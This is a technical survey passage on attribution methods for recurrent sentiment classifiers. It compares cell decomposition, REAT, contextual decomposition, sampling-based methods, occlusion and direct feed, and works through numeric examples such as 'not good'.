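The simplest rule credits each word with the change that occurred when the network read it. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, applied this rule to the LSTM's cell state $c_t$. Since $c_0 = 0$ and $h_T = o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)$, the last hidden state is a sum of successive differences:

$$h_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} o_T \odot \left[\tanh(c_j) - \tanh(c_{j-1})\right].$$

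Multiplying the $j$-th term by the readout vector $w$ gives a score for word $j$. The scores and the final layer's constant $b$ add up exactly to the logit.

This rule can mislead because later words can erase what an earlier word stored. Suppose one cell entry receives 0.8 from the first word of a two-word text. The second word adds nothing and sets the forget gate to 0.1, so the entry falls to 0.08. With an open output gate and a readout weight of 1, the first word scores $\tanh(0.8) = 0.664$ and the second scores $0.080 - 0.664 = -0.584$. The first word looks strongly positive, although almost none of its contribution reached the output. Murdoch and Szlam found that such scores produced many false positives.

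Their improved version follows each word's contribution to the end of the text. Let $m_t$ again be the new content that the LSTM computes at word $t$. Applying $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot m_t$ repeatedly gives

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = f_T \odot f_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{j+1} \odot i_j \odot m_j.$$

Here $e_j$ is what word $j$ wrote into the cell, multiplied by every later forget gate. The word's score is

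$$s_j = w^\top \left( o_T \odot \left[\tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_j) - \tanh(e_1 + \cdots + e_{j-1})\right] \right).$$

In the two-word example, the first word now scores 0.080 and the second scores zero. These scores match what remains in the cell, but they don't show that the second word removed nine tenths of the evidence. They take little compute, because $e_1 + \cdots + e_j$ equals $c_j$ multiplied by the later forget gates, and a single run of the network produces both. A phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. Murdoch and Szlam used averages of such scores to find phrases for a simple rule-based classifier.

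The formula adds the words in text order, which affects their scores because $\tanh$ flattens out. If two words each contribute 1 to the same cell entry, the earlier word scores $\tanh(1) = 0.762$ and the later one only $\tanh(2) - \tanh(1) = 0.202$.

A bigger problem is that the gates and content at each word depend on the words before it. In "not good", the network computes the input gate for "good" partly from the state that "not" left behind. Cell decomposition attributes the resulting $i_2 \odot m_2$ entirely to "good". If "not" caused the network to store "good" as negative evidence, "good" receives a negative score and "not" may receive none. The phrase has a sensible score, but the scores of its words don't show that one modified the other.

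### The same idea for a GRU

In a GRU, the update gate $z_t$ already keeps a fraction of the old state, to which the network adds something new. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, used this to define a method called REAT. For a phrase that runs from word $q$ to word $r$, its score is

$$w^\top \left( \left[h_r - z_r \odot \cdots \odot z_q \odot h_{q-1}\right] \odot z_{r+1} \odot \cdots \odot z_T \right).$$

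The bracket contains the state at the end of the phrase minus what remains of the state from before the phrase. The later update gates reduce this difference to the part that remains at the end of the text. Since the GRU doesn't apply a further $\tanh$ to its state, the order of addition doesn't matter.

For an LSTM, Du and colleagues treat $c_t$ as roughly $h_t / o_t$ and replace the update gate $z_t$ with $f_t \odot o_t / o_{t-1}$. The terms still add up exactly to $h_T$, but this is weak evidence that they split $h_T$ correctly, because the sum telescopes whatever multiplier one uses. Their interpretation is also less certain, because the multiplier is supposed to be a fraction between 0 and 1 but can be larger. For example, it is 7.2 when the forget gate is 0.9 and the output gate goes from 0.1 to 0.8.

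REAT has the same limitation as cell decomposition when one word modifies another. A phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores, and each word's score includes the effect of earlier words on its gates.

### Contextual decomposition

Contextual decomposition, or CD, separates these influences inside the gates. Murdoch and colleagues choose a phrase, from word $q$ to word $r$, and split both LSTM states at every step into a part due to the phrase alone and a remainder:

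$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t.$$

The remainder, $\gamma$, includes contributions from other words and anything that results from an interaction between the phrase and other words. All four vectors start at zero. After the last word, the logit is

$$w^\top \beta_T + w^\top \gamma_T + b,$$

and $w^\top \beta_T$ is the phrase's score. Changing the phrase means running the whole calculation again with a different split.

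At each word, the calculation begins with the gates. The input gate has four inputs: the current word, the phrase's part of the previous state, the remainder's part and the bias. CD writes the gate as a sum of four shares,

$$i_t = L_\sigma(W_i x_t) + L_\sigma(U_i \beta_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(U_i \gamma_{t-1}) + L_\sigma(b_i).$$

$L_\sigma$ is a rule that divides the value of $\sigma$ among its inputs, so that the shares add up to the gate's true value. Murdoch and colleagues call this step linearizing, although it does not use a tangent line. The same kind of rule divides the forget gate and the new content $m_t$, with $L_{\tanh}$ replacing $L_\sigma$ for $m_t$.

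It helps to group the shares. Let $P$ be the phrase's share of a gate, $R$ the remainder's share and $B$ the bias's share. If the current word is inside the phrase, its share belongs to $P$, and otherwise it belongs to $R$. Each gate is then $P + R + B$, and the product $i_t \odot m_t$ expands into nine terms. CD assigns three of them to the phrase:

$$\beta^u_t = P_i \odot P_m + P_i \odot B_m + B_i \odot P_m.$$

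The other six terms go to the remainder. Five contain at least one factor $R$, so they involve words outside the phrase. The sixth is $B_i \odot B_m$, which comes from the biases alone. Assigning this term to the phrase would make the phrase accumulate a score even at words that come before it.

The old cell state also passes through the forget gate, and CD splits that product as

$$\beta^f_t = (P_f + B_f) \odot \beta^c_{t-1}, \qquad \gamma^f_t = R_f \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + f_t \odot \gamma^c_{t-1}.$$

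Adding the two sources gives the phrase's contribution to the new cell state, $\beta^c_t = \beta^f_t + \beta^u_t$. The remainder is $\gamma^c_t = \gamma^f_t + \gamma^u_t$, where $\gamma^u_t$ is the sum of the six terms above.

To obtain the hidden state, CD divides $\tanh(c_t)$ between the two parts of the cell but leaves the output gate whole:

$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma^c_t).$$

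Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate unsplit, unlike the other gates, because they found that splitting it did not improve the results. A phrase's score therefore still depends on the output gate at the last word, which every word in the text can influence.

CD's score for an early phrase in a long review may depend heavily on the forget-gate bias. Once the phrase has ended, each new word's influence on the gate falls under $R_f$, so CD leaves it out when it reduces the phrase's part of the cell. For example, a bias of 1 alone would set the gate to 0.731. If later words raise it to 0.99, the real cell still holds 90% of what the phrase added after ten such words. But $\beta^c$ has shrunk to $0.731^{10}$, or 4%, ignoring any influence of the phrase on the gate, and the rest has moved into the remainder. If a later word instead nearly closes the gate, CD keeps 73% of the phrase's part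 although the network has erased almost all of it, and the remainder contains a negative amount that cancels it.

The vector $\beta_T$ can represent the phrase in other calculations. Murdoch and colleagues averaged these vectors over many texts and found the nearest neighbors of words and two-part interactions. The neighbors of "not bad" included "never dull" and "never fails", and those of "not entertaining" included "not funny" and "not engaging". They describe these results as anecdotal.

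### How the shares are calculated

The rule $L$ must divide the value of a curved function among its inputs. Adding the inputs one at a time and recording each increase would work, but the result would depend on the order, as in cell decomposition. The inputs to a gate have no natural order, so Murdoch and colleagues average over all possible orders. With two inputs there are two orders, and the share of $y_1$ is

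$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(y_1) + \tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\right].$$

The first term is the effect of adding $y_1$ to zero, and the other two give its effect when $y_2$ is already present. The average of these two effects is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds.

For example, let the phrase supply $y_1 = 1$ and the rest of the text supply $y_2 = -0.5$. The phrase's share is

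$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.762 + 0.462 + 0.462\right] = 0.843.$$

The remainder gets −0.381, and the two shares add up to $\tanh(0.5) = 0.462$. If the rest of the text supplies −2 instead, the phrase's share is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.762 - 0.762 + 0.964\right] = 0.482.$$

The remainder's share is now −1.244, and the total is $\tanh(-1) = -0.762$. The phrase's input is the same in both cases, but its share falls by 43% because the context has moved the input to $\tanh$ into the function's flat region.

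Murdoch and colleagues obtained better results when they considered only orders in which the bias comes first, so that its share is $\sigma(b_i)$ or $\tanh(b_g)$. Because $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, the changes caused by the inputs add up to the sigmoid's output minus 0.5, and the bias's share includes the remaining 0.5. With four inputs, fixing the bias first reduces the number of orders from 24 to 6.

### One network, opposite scores

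The difference between cell decomposition and CD is easiest to see in the hypothetical LSTM from the introduction, where "not" moves "good" from the cell entry with a readout weight of +1 to the entry with a weight of −1. Suppose "good" supplies content of 0.762 and the two input gates have biases of 5 and −5, so the first is normally open (0.993) and the second shut (0.007). When "not" comes before "good", it subtracts 10 from the first gate's input and adds 10 to the second's, but it writes nothing into either entry.

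For "not good", the two cell entries end at 0.005 and 0.756, and the logit is $0.005 - 0.639 = -0.63$. Cell decomposition attributes all of this to "good" and none to "not".

CD gives a different answer when the chosen phrase is "good". The first input gate has a bias share of 0.993 and a remainder share of −0.987, which "not" causes. Only the bias share counts toward the phrase, so the phrase receives $0.993 \times 0.762 = 0.756$ in the first entry and 0.005 in the second. After the split of $\tanh$, "good" scores +0.64, and the remainder is −1.27. The word "not" alone scores zero because its only effect is an interaction with another word. The whole phrase "not good" scores −0.63.

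Subtracting the parts' scores from the whole's score gives an interaction score of $-0.63 - 0.64 - 0 = -1.27$. CD can therefore represent "good" as positive and its combination with "not" as the source of the negative sentiment. Cell decomposition always gives an interaction score of zero because it defines a phrase's score as the sum of its words' scores. The first-order expansion misses such complete gate reversals and performs worst here, giving the whole text a logit of +0.55.

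Both divisions use the same recorded states and add up to the same logit. Whether "good" should be positive or negative depends on what one wants to know. The value −0.63 is correct for what the network finally stored when it read the word, while CD's value is more useful for finding what the word would have contributed without the reversal.

### The dependence on context

CD aims to isolate what comes "solely" from the phrase, but the $\tanh$ example shows that it doesn't fully succeed. This is the main objection in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019), which proposes two requirements for scores meant to explain how phrases combine. Let $\phi(p, x)$ be the score of phrase $p$ in text $x$.

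Non-additivity means that a phrase's score should not simply be the sum of its words' scores:

$$\phi(p, x) \neq \sum_{x_i \in p} \phi(x_i, x).$$

CD meets this requirement, while cell decomposition and REAT do not. The requirement should only be that a method allows the two sides of the inequality to differ. Requiring them to differ in every case is too strong, because a network may add the effects of two words without any interaction, and a good method should then give a simple sum.

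Context independence means that the phrase should have the same score in any other text $\tilde{x}$ that contains it:

$$\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x}).$$

Jin and colleagues derive the requirement of context independence from the purpose of an interaction score. The score measures what combining "not" with "interesting" adds by comparing the pair's score with the scores of its parts. If the score of "interesting" already includes some of the effect of "not", the comparison underestimates the interaction. CD violates context independence because $\gamma$ appears in the formula for the phrase's share. The undivided output gate also makes the share depend on context.

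Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, make a similar point about CD in language models, which predict the next word. In their experiments, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together reproduced the logits with a relative error below 0.00001. They note that this small error does not show whether CD correctly separates the phrase's contribution from that of its context, since changing the words outside the phrase can still change $\beta$.

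The objection is convincing if the aim is to assign "not good" a single score that holds across reviews, but it matters less for explaining one prediction. A positive phrase in a review that has already saturated the network may really have less effect than the same phrase elsewhere, and a fixed score would hide this. Context-independent scores also can't, in general, add up to the output by themselves. If "good" always has the same positive score, something else must account for the negative output of "not good".

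### Averaging over sampled contexts

Jin and colleagues' solution is to average the phrase's effect over many contexts. They remove the words near the phrase, replace them with words drawn from a language model, and measure the effect of masking the phrase. If $\delta$ marks the positions of the replaced words and $s$ is the network's output score, the quantity they want is

$$\phi(p) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}_\delta}\left[s(x_{-\delta}; \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\delta} \setminus p; \hat{x}_\delta)\right].$$

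Here $x_{-\delta}$ is the text without the replaced words, $\hat{x}_\delta$ is a sampled replacement, and $\setminus p$ means that the phrase is masked. For "very" in "The film is very interesting", the procedure might change the words on either side of "very" several times and average the effect of removing "very" from each version.

Sampling and occlusion, or SOC, applies the formula directly. It replaces the phrase with padding tokens, written $0_p$, and averages over a set $S$ of samples:

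$$\phi_{SOC}(p) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{\hat{x}_\delta \in S} \left[s(x_{-\delta}; \hat{x}_\delta) - s(x_{-\{\delta, p\}}; \hat{x}_\delta; 0_p)\right].$$

This works with any classifier, since it needs only inputs and outputs.

Sampling and contextual decomposition, or SCD, performs the averaging inside the network. It runs the sampled texts through the network and records the input $h$ to each nonlinear function. In this formula, $h$ is the input to one such function, $\sigma$ stands for that function, and $\beta$ is the phrase's part of the input. The phrase's part of the output is

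$$\beta' = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{h \in S} \left[\sigma(h) - \sigma(h - \beta)\right].$$

In the $\tanh$ example, suppose the sampled contexts supply −2, −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the phrase's input of 1 then has effects of 0.202, 0.924 and 0.443, and the phrase's share is their average, 0.523. With the same samples, the share is the same whether the original context supplied −0.5 or −2.

SCD also treats the multiplications in an LSTM differently from CD. If two factors have parts $\beta_1 + \gamma_1$ and $\beta_2 + \gamma_2$, the phrase receives

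$$\beta' = \mathbb{E}\left[(\beta_1 + \gamma_1) \odot (\beta_2 + \gamma_2) - \gamma_1 \odot \gamma_2\right].$$

CD assigns the products of a phrase with its context to the remainder. SCD counts them as part of the phrase's contribution but averages them over sampled contexts, so an unusual context should have little influence.

For the sampler, Jin and colleagues trained forward and backward LSTM language models on the classifier's training data. They drew 20 samples and replaced 10 words next to the phrase. Larger windows improved the scores at first but then made little difference. Sampling worked much better than filling the same positions with padding.

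Neither method is fully independent of context. Words beyond the window stay in place and influence the sampler's replacements. Ten words cover much of a typical sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but only a small part of an average Yelp review. Jin and colleagues explained only Yelp texts of up to 40 words, so their results don't show how well the window works on long reviews. The scores also depend on the sampler itself, a second model that may generate unrealistic text or repeat the biases of the training data.

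### Removing the phrase or feeding it alone

Plain occlusion compares the output for the original text with the output after the phrase has been masked:

$$\phi_{occ}(p, x) = s(x) - s(x_{-p}; 0_p).$$

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, introduced an erasure method for language networks that sets a word's vector to zero and calculates the relative change in the negative log-probability of the correct label. Their printed formula has the opposite sign from the scores they report. A relative change can exaggerate the importance of words in confident predictions. If erasing a word lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.5, the relative change is 68, but if it lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the relative change is only 1.4. The logit falls by 4.6 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, and these changes are easier to compare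 with the scores of other methods.

Replacing a word's vector with zeros doesn't fully remove the word, because the network's gates and biases still update the state at that position. Deleting the word avoids this update but moves all later words closer to the earlier ones. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) uses deletion to calculate an "omission score", which measures how far the sentence vector moves when a word is missing. The score identifies important words but does not show whether they are positive or negative.

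Direct feed, the opposite of occlusion, gives the network only the phrase and takes the output as the phrase's score. Jin and colleagues describe this as a simple baseline that earlier research had neglected. The score is fully independent of context and can reflect interactions between the words in the phrase. For a single word, the hidden state is the unigram vector $g(x_t)$ from the first-order expansion, so direct feed and the expansion give the word the same score, apart from the constant $b$.

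The hypothetical LSTM gives these scores for the text "not good":

| Method | "not" | "good" | "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell decomposition | 0 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | +0.64 | −0.63 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| Direct feed | 0 | +0.63 | −0.63 |

Occlusion gives "good" a negative score because removing the word makes the text less negative. Jin and colleagues use "not interesting" to illustrate the same problem. Occlusion also counts the reversal twice, since removing either word eliminates it. The two word scores therefore add up to −1.90, three times the real logit.

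Direct feed gives nearly the same scores as CD in this example and is far simpler. Its weakness is that a network trained on whole reviews may behave strangely when it receives a fragment. To demonstrate this, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM on the usual sentences plus isolated words with reversed labels. Its accuracy did not change, but the correlation between direct-feed scores and the weights of a bag-of-words classifier fell from 0.68 to −0.38. The correlations for SOC and SCD were still above 0.60. The experiment shows that a network's response to a word on its own can be almost unrelated to its response to the same word in a sentence. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the network was built to make direct feed fail. The risk is probably smaller for networks trained on the treebank's labeled phrases, which include many short fragments.

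Occlusion also gives the network unfamiliar inputs. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested occlusion and CD on a task with known answers. They trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to find two marked numbers in a sequence and either add or subtract them. For addition, both methods' scores matched the numbers almost perfectly. For subtraction, the scores should correlate 100% with the first number and −100% with the second. Averaged over 50 networks, the correlations were 99% and −69% for occlusion, and −26% and −50% for CD.

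Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because the networks had not been trained on sequences with only one marked number, and that CD failed because saturated gates made its shares inaccurate. CD may also have failed partly because it assigns interactions to the remainder. The network subtracts the second number only because another number came before it, so the minus sign depends on an interaction. A network with one hidden entry is much simpler than a sentiment model, and both methods did well when Arras and colleagues used them to choose which words to delete from film reviews. Still, the failures on the subtraction task are a reason for caution about using either method for negation, where word order and gates matter in a similar way.

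### Choosing phrases and interactions

All these methods score a phrase that someone has already chosen. A text of 40 words contains 820 runs of consecutive words, which is too many to read. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, developed agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) to find the informative ones. It starts with the CD scores of single words and selects the highest. It then extends each selected group by one neighboring word, calculates how much the score changes, and continues with the extensions that change it most. It ends when it has selected every word, producing a tree of phrases. For "not very good", the tree might first join "very" and "good" into a positive phrase and then add "not", which makes the whole negative. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) lists HEDGE, a later top-down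 method, as an alternative.

Singh and colleagues also changed CD's rules so that it would work on image networks. They divide a bias between the phrase and the remainder in proportion to the size of their inputs:

$$\beta' = W\beta + \frac{|W\beta|}{|W\beta| + |W\gamma|}\, b.$$

For the ReLU function, common in image networks, the phrase's part is the function applied to $\beta$. Jin and colleagues describe the same rule for other nonlinear functions. With $\tanh$, a phrase input of 1 would give 0.762 whatever the context. But the bias rule makes the phrase's part depend on context again. If the phrase contributes 3 and the bias is 0.4, the phrase's part becomes 3.3 when the remainder is −1 and 3.1 when the remainder is −9.

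Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, generalized CD to let the user choose which interactions count toward the phrase's contribution. By their count, the two products in the cell update expand into 15 terms, and the original CD assigns five of them to the phrase. They argue that CD loses relevant information when it excludes every interaction with later words. In "The boys near the car greet", for example, the plural subject determines the verb's form, but the words in between determine when that information becomes relevant.

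Their preferred set therefore includes products of the phrase's content and the context's gate, but still excludes products of the context's content and the phrase's gate. Adding the first kind to CD in the hypothetical LSTM changes the score of "good" in "not good" from +0.64 to −0.63, the same score that cell decomposition gives. The rule makes sense for tracking a subject through a sentence, but it would hide the negation that CD was meant to reveal.

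Jumelet and colleagues also split the output gate and reject the rule that the bias always comes first. They think this rule gives the bias too large a share, because that share doesn't depend on the size of the other inputs. They realized that this choice mattered only after their paper was reviewed. Using all orders changed their numbers but not their main conclusions.

### Requirements and costs

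In cell decomposition and REAT, the scores of all the words in a text add up to the logit, apart from $b$. In contextual decomposition (CD), a phrase's score and its own remainder add up to the logit, but the scores of separate words or phrases generally don't, because CD leaves their interactions out of every score. The amounts of computation given below exclude training the network or the sampler.

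| Method | What it needs | Do the parts sum exactly to the output? | Vector or score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order expansion | Network weights and Jacobians | No, the sum is approximate | Vector | One run, plus about $T^2/2$ matrix-vector products |
| Cell decomposition | LSTM cell states and gates | Yes, over all words | Vector, usually reduced to a score | One run for all phrases |
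| REAT | Hidden states and gates | Yes, over all words | Vector, usually reduced to a score | One run for all phrases |
| CD | LSTM weights and states | Yes, phrase plus remainder | Vector | About one run per phrase |
| Generalized CD | LSTM weights and states, and a chosen set of interactions | Yes, phrase plus remainder | Vector | About one run per phrase |
| ACD | Network weights and states | Yes, phrase plus remainder | Vector for each phrase, and a tree | About one run per candidate phrase |
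| SCD | Network weights and states, and a sampler | Yes, if the remainder is whatever is left over | Vector | About one run per sample, plus the decomposition, for each phrase |
| SOC | Outputs and a sampler | No | Score | Two runs per sample, or 40 per phrase with 20 samples |
| Occlusion | Outputs | No | Score | One run per phrase, plus one for the full text |
| Direct feed | Outputs | No | Score, with the phrase's own hidden state available as a vector | One short run per phrase |

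## Turning a phrase vector into a polarity score

An n-gram vector has as many entries as the hidden state, and no single entry has a known meaning. To find out whether the vector counts for or against a positive verdict, Sun and Lu multiply it by the network's readout vector $w$. The result is the n-gram's polarity score:

$$s_{i:t} = w^\top v_{i:t}.$$

Adding $s$ to the logit multiplies the odds of a positive verdict by $e^s$. A score of −0.49, for example, multiplies them by 0.61.

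### Why use the readout vector

Multiplying by any fixed vector would produce a number, but only the readout vector makes the numbers add up to the output:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} s_{i:t} = w^\top \hat h_t \approx w^\top h_t = \text{logit} - b.$$

The sum on the left is the context score. In contextual decomposition (CD), the corresponding sum is exact.

Training also favors the direction of $w$, because the derivative of the usual loss with respect to the last hidden state is always a multiple of $w$. For a text with label $y$ (+1 or −1) and logit $\ell$, this derivative is $-y\,(1 - \sigma(y\ell))\,w$. Two last hidden states with the same product $w^\top h_T$ receive the same probability, even if they differ in other ways.

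Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, had already used polarity scores for single words. Their basic model has no recurrence. It gives each word vector $e_j$ an attention weight $\alpha_j$, a positive number that depends on the other words, and the weights in a text add up to 1. The text's score is then a weighted average of word scores, and its sign decides the class:

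$$s = \sum_j \alpha_j s_j, \qquad s_j = w^\top e_j.$$

Near the end of training, gradient descent tends to raise the score $s_j$ for words that occur only in positive texts and lower it for words that occur only in negative ones, while the scores of neutral words stay near zero. The derivation behind this result assumes balanced data in which every word belongs to one of these three types, but the scores separated in the same way on real film reviews.

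This is a good reason to expect sentiment in the scores of directly trained word vectors, but a weaker one for n-gram vectors, which training shapes only indirectly, through the gates and recurrent matrices. The 2020 paper also tests a version with an LSTM below the attention layer. That version scores hidden states instead of word vectors, so each score reflects all the input up to that point.

### Three scores for "not good"

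The two-entry Elman network from the first-order expansion shows how easy it is to confuse these quantities. Let $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, so a vector's score is the sum of its entries. "Good" alone has the vector $(0, 0.9)$ and scores 0.9. "Not" alone has the vector $(-0.6, 0.6)$ and scores 0. The table gives the scores for "not good" with the two recurrent matrices used earlier.

| Score for "not good" | $U = I$ | $U = 2I$ |
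|---|---|---|
| Polarity score of the bigram vector, $w^\top v_{1:2}$ | −0.49 | −0.97 |
| Context score, $w^\top (v_{1:2} + v_{2:2})$ | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| True output, $w^\top h_2$ | +0.43 | +0.16 |

The network's output for "not good" is positive, even though the bigram vector scores −0.49. That score is misleading on its own because it leaves out the +0.9 that the word "good" contributes.

The context score includes that contribution. With $U = I$, the errors in the two entries largely cancel, and the score is within 0.02 of the true output. With $U = 2I$, the score is −0.07, which has the wrong sign. A reader would conclude that the network has just about learned to negate "good", when the network still classifies the phrase as positive.

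Of the three, only the true output gives the network's prediction, but it doesn't explain how the network reached it. The word "not" has cut the score of "good" by more than half, but +0.43 alone could suggest that the network ignores "not". The zero for "not" alone is misleading for the same reason.

In a longer text, the context score at "good" also includes n-grams that begin before "not". The score for "not good" as a unit includes only the n-grams that begin at "not" or later. It equals the context score of the phrase on its own, so it is the same in every text.

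The choice of score affects published comparisons between models. In their tests of negation, Sun and Lu scored GRUs and LSTMs by the bigram vector. They used the context score for a transformer and for two simpler models that add up weighted word vectors, because the n-gram vectors of those models involve only one word. In the two-entry network, switching from the bigram score to the context score changes "not good" from −0.49 to +0.41. A model scored by its bigram vector has an easier test because the score leaves out the adjective's own contribution.

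### The interaction score

The interaction score of a phrase is the score of the whole minus the scores of its parts:

$$I(\text{not good}) = s(\text{not good}) - s(\text{not}) - s(\text{good}).$$

Murdoch and colleagues calculate the interaction score from CD scores, using the negation word and the phrase it negates as the parts. For longer phrases, the score depends on how the phrase is split. "Not very good" can be split into "not" and "very good" or into three words, and the two scores differ by the interaction between "very" and "good".

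In the first-order expansion, the score of the whole must be the context score. The contribution of "good" then cancels, which leaves

$$I(\text{not good}) = w^\top \left[A(\text{good}) - I\right] g(\text{not}),$$

where the $I$ in the brackets is the identity matrix. The interaction is therefore the change that "good" makes to the score of "not". In the example it is −0.49 for $U = I$ and −0.97 for $U = 2I$. The true outputs give −0.47 and −0.74. Here the interaction happens to equal the bigram's polarity score, but only because "not" alone scores zero. Subtracting the parts from the bigram's polarity score would be a mistake, since it removes a contribution from "good" that was never there, and would give −1.39 for $U = I$.

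A negative interaction score doesn't show that a phrase is negative or that "not" reverses sentiment. Evidence of reversal requires a negative interaction with positive words and a positive one with negative words. In this network, "not bad" has the same bigram vector as "not good", so both have an interaction score of −0.49, and the network has learned only that "not" is negative.

### Two outputs and the zero point

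When a network has two outputs, a phrase's score is the difference between the scores from the two rows of weights. Murdoch and colleagues report that, apart from a factor of two, this difference was essentially the same as the score from either row alone. This is to be expected, because with two classes each training example changes the two rows by equal and opposite amounts, so rows that start out small end up nearly opposite.

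The difference between the rows is still the safer choice, because adding the same vector to both rows doesn't change the probabilities but can change a single row's score. The rows $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(-0.5, -0.5)$ give $w = (1, 1)$, and the positive row gives "not good" a context score of +0.21 when $U = I$. After we add $(1, 0)$ to both rows, the network makes the same predictions, but the positive row now gives the phrase a score of −0.39.

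Murdoch and Szlam exponentiate the scores, then divide a phrase's average contribution to one class by its average contribution to the other. For a single occurrence of the phrase, this ratio is $e^s$, so the neutral value is 1 instead of 0.

With five classes, the difference depends on which two rows one compares. Sun and Lu avoided this problem on the five sentiment levels of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) by training the network to predict one number from −2 to +2. Scores from that network are in rating points, not logits, so they aren't comparable with scores from their two-class network.

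A polarity score of zero means that the n-gram leaves the logit unchanged, but because of the output bias $b$, the boundary between the classes lies where $w^\top h_T = -b$. If $b = -0.5$, the network with $U = I$ classifies "not good" as negative, with a logit of −0.07, although the phrase itself raises the logit by 0.43. The bias applies once to the whole text, so adding it to each phrase would count it many times. An interaction score computed from outputs is also too low by $b$ unless one first removes the bias from each of the three outputs.

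Biases inside the recurrence also shift the scores, so even a word with an all-zero vector usually has a nonzero score. One could subtract the score of a padding token, or the average score of the vocabulary, from every unigram's score. This keeps the words in the same order but can change which ones count as positive, and the scores no longer add up to the logit unless one adds the subtracted amounts back.

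### The end of the phrase or the end of the text

The polarity score $w^\top v_{i:t}$ is computed at the phrase's last word, whereas CD scores the phrase after the last word of the text. A comparable first-order score requires carrying the phrase's vectors through all the later words before multiplying by $w$.

Suppose a third word with the vector $(0.8, 0)$ follows "not good" in the network with $U = I$. Its matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(0.36, 1)$, which shrinks the first entry of every earlier vector. This removes most of the contribution of "not", which goes from −0.49 to −0.10, while the contribution of "good" stays at 0.9. The score of "not good" therefore rises from 0.41 when the phrase ends to 0.80 one word later.

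Sun and Lu show a similar change in a sentence containing "never", scored by a simplified recurrent model. "Never" alone has a strongly negative score, but most of the n-grams that begin with it have positive scores. Each of those n-gram scores includes the effect of later words on "never", so it doesn't measure the sentiment of the word by itself.

In long reviews, much of a score can fade even if only neutral words follow. Near a resting state of the network, each neutral word multiplies the phrase vector $v$ by roughly the same Jacobian. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* separates that Jacobian into modes, which are directions $r_a$ that it only rescales, each by its own factor $\lambda_a$. If $\ell_a^\top v$ is the amount of $v$ in mode $a$, the score after $k$ neutral words is

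$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \,(w^\top r_a)(\ell_a^\top v).$$

At $k = 0$ this is the ordinary polarity score. As $k$ grows, only the modes with $\lambda_a$ near 1 still contribute much. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while most others faded much faster. After 50 words, a mode with a time constant of 1,000 retains 95% of its contribution, but one with a time constant of 10 retains less than 1%. The score at the end of a long text depends mainly on $\ell_1^\top v$, the amount of $v$ in the slowest mode, which can differ from $w^\top v$ in size and sign.

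Maheswaranathan and Sussillo observed this fading in their GRU. A sentiment word's effect on the readout started large and took about 50 words to settle at a lasting value, so words near the end of a review had extra weight. The extra weight rarely decided the classification. When they added 50 padding tokens to every review so that the extra weight could fade, test accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points, or 20 reviews. They also found that the learned starting state amplified the first words of a review. A phrase fed to this network alone is at both the beginning and the end of its text, so direct feed probably overstates how much the phrase would count in the middle of a review.

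The score at the end of a phrase measures the network's immediate response to it, and the score at the end of the text measures the phrase's remaining effect on the final prediction. If the network averages its hidden states before classifying, the right score is instead the average of the phrase's scores at all positions from its first word onward.

### Scores from different networks

A phrase that scores 2 in one network and 1 in another isn't necessarily more positive in the first. Sun and Lu trained attention models on SST with different values of a scaling factor that controls how unequal the attention weights can be. Raising the factor from 10 to 100 widened the range of word scores from roughly ±10 to roughly ±20, but test accuracy fell from 82.2% to 81.2%.

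A score has three factors, the cosine $\rho$ of the angle between the two vectors and their lengths:

$$w^\top v = \rho\, \|w\|\, \|v\|.$$

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) used this breakdown in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* to study networks trained on neuroscience tasks. Networks that started with large output weights still had larger ones after training than networks that started with small ones, and a smaller $\rho$ compensated for the difference. The length of $w$ can therefore reflect how large the output weights were set before training.

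Dividing all of a network's scores by their standard deviation over a fixed list of phrases leaves zero where it was and preserves the scores' relative sizes within the network. This is better than using $\rho$ itself as the score, which removes both lengths, so that a vector a hundred times shorter would get the same value despite contributing almost nothing.

Murdoch and colleagues instead divided each score by the standard deviation within its review when they used integrated gradients, a competing method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank text to the real one. This makes the scores within one review easier to read, but it also makes a review whose words score 0.1 and −0.1 look identical to one whose words score 2 and −2.

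### A fitted axis instead of the readout

One can also find a sentiment direction without using $w$. The simplest way is to average the vectors for a list of positive words and for a list of negative words, then subtract one average from the other. A more flexible way is to train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts sentiment from the network's vectors. Both can separate positive from negative phrases more accurately than the readout, because they are fitted to that task.

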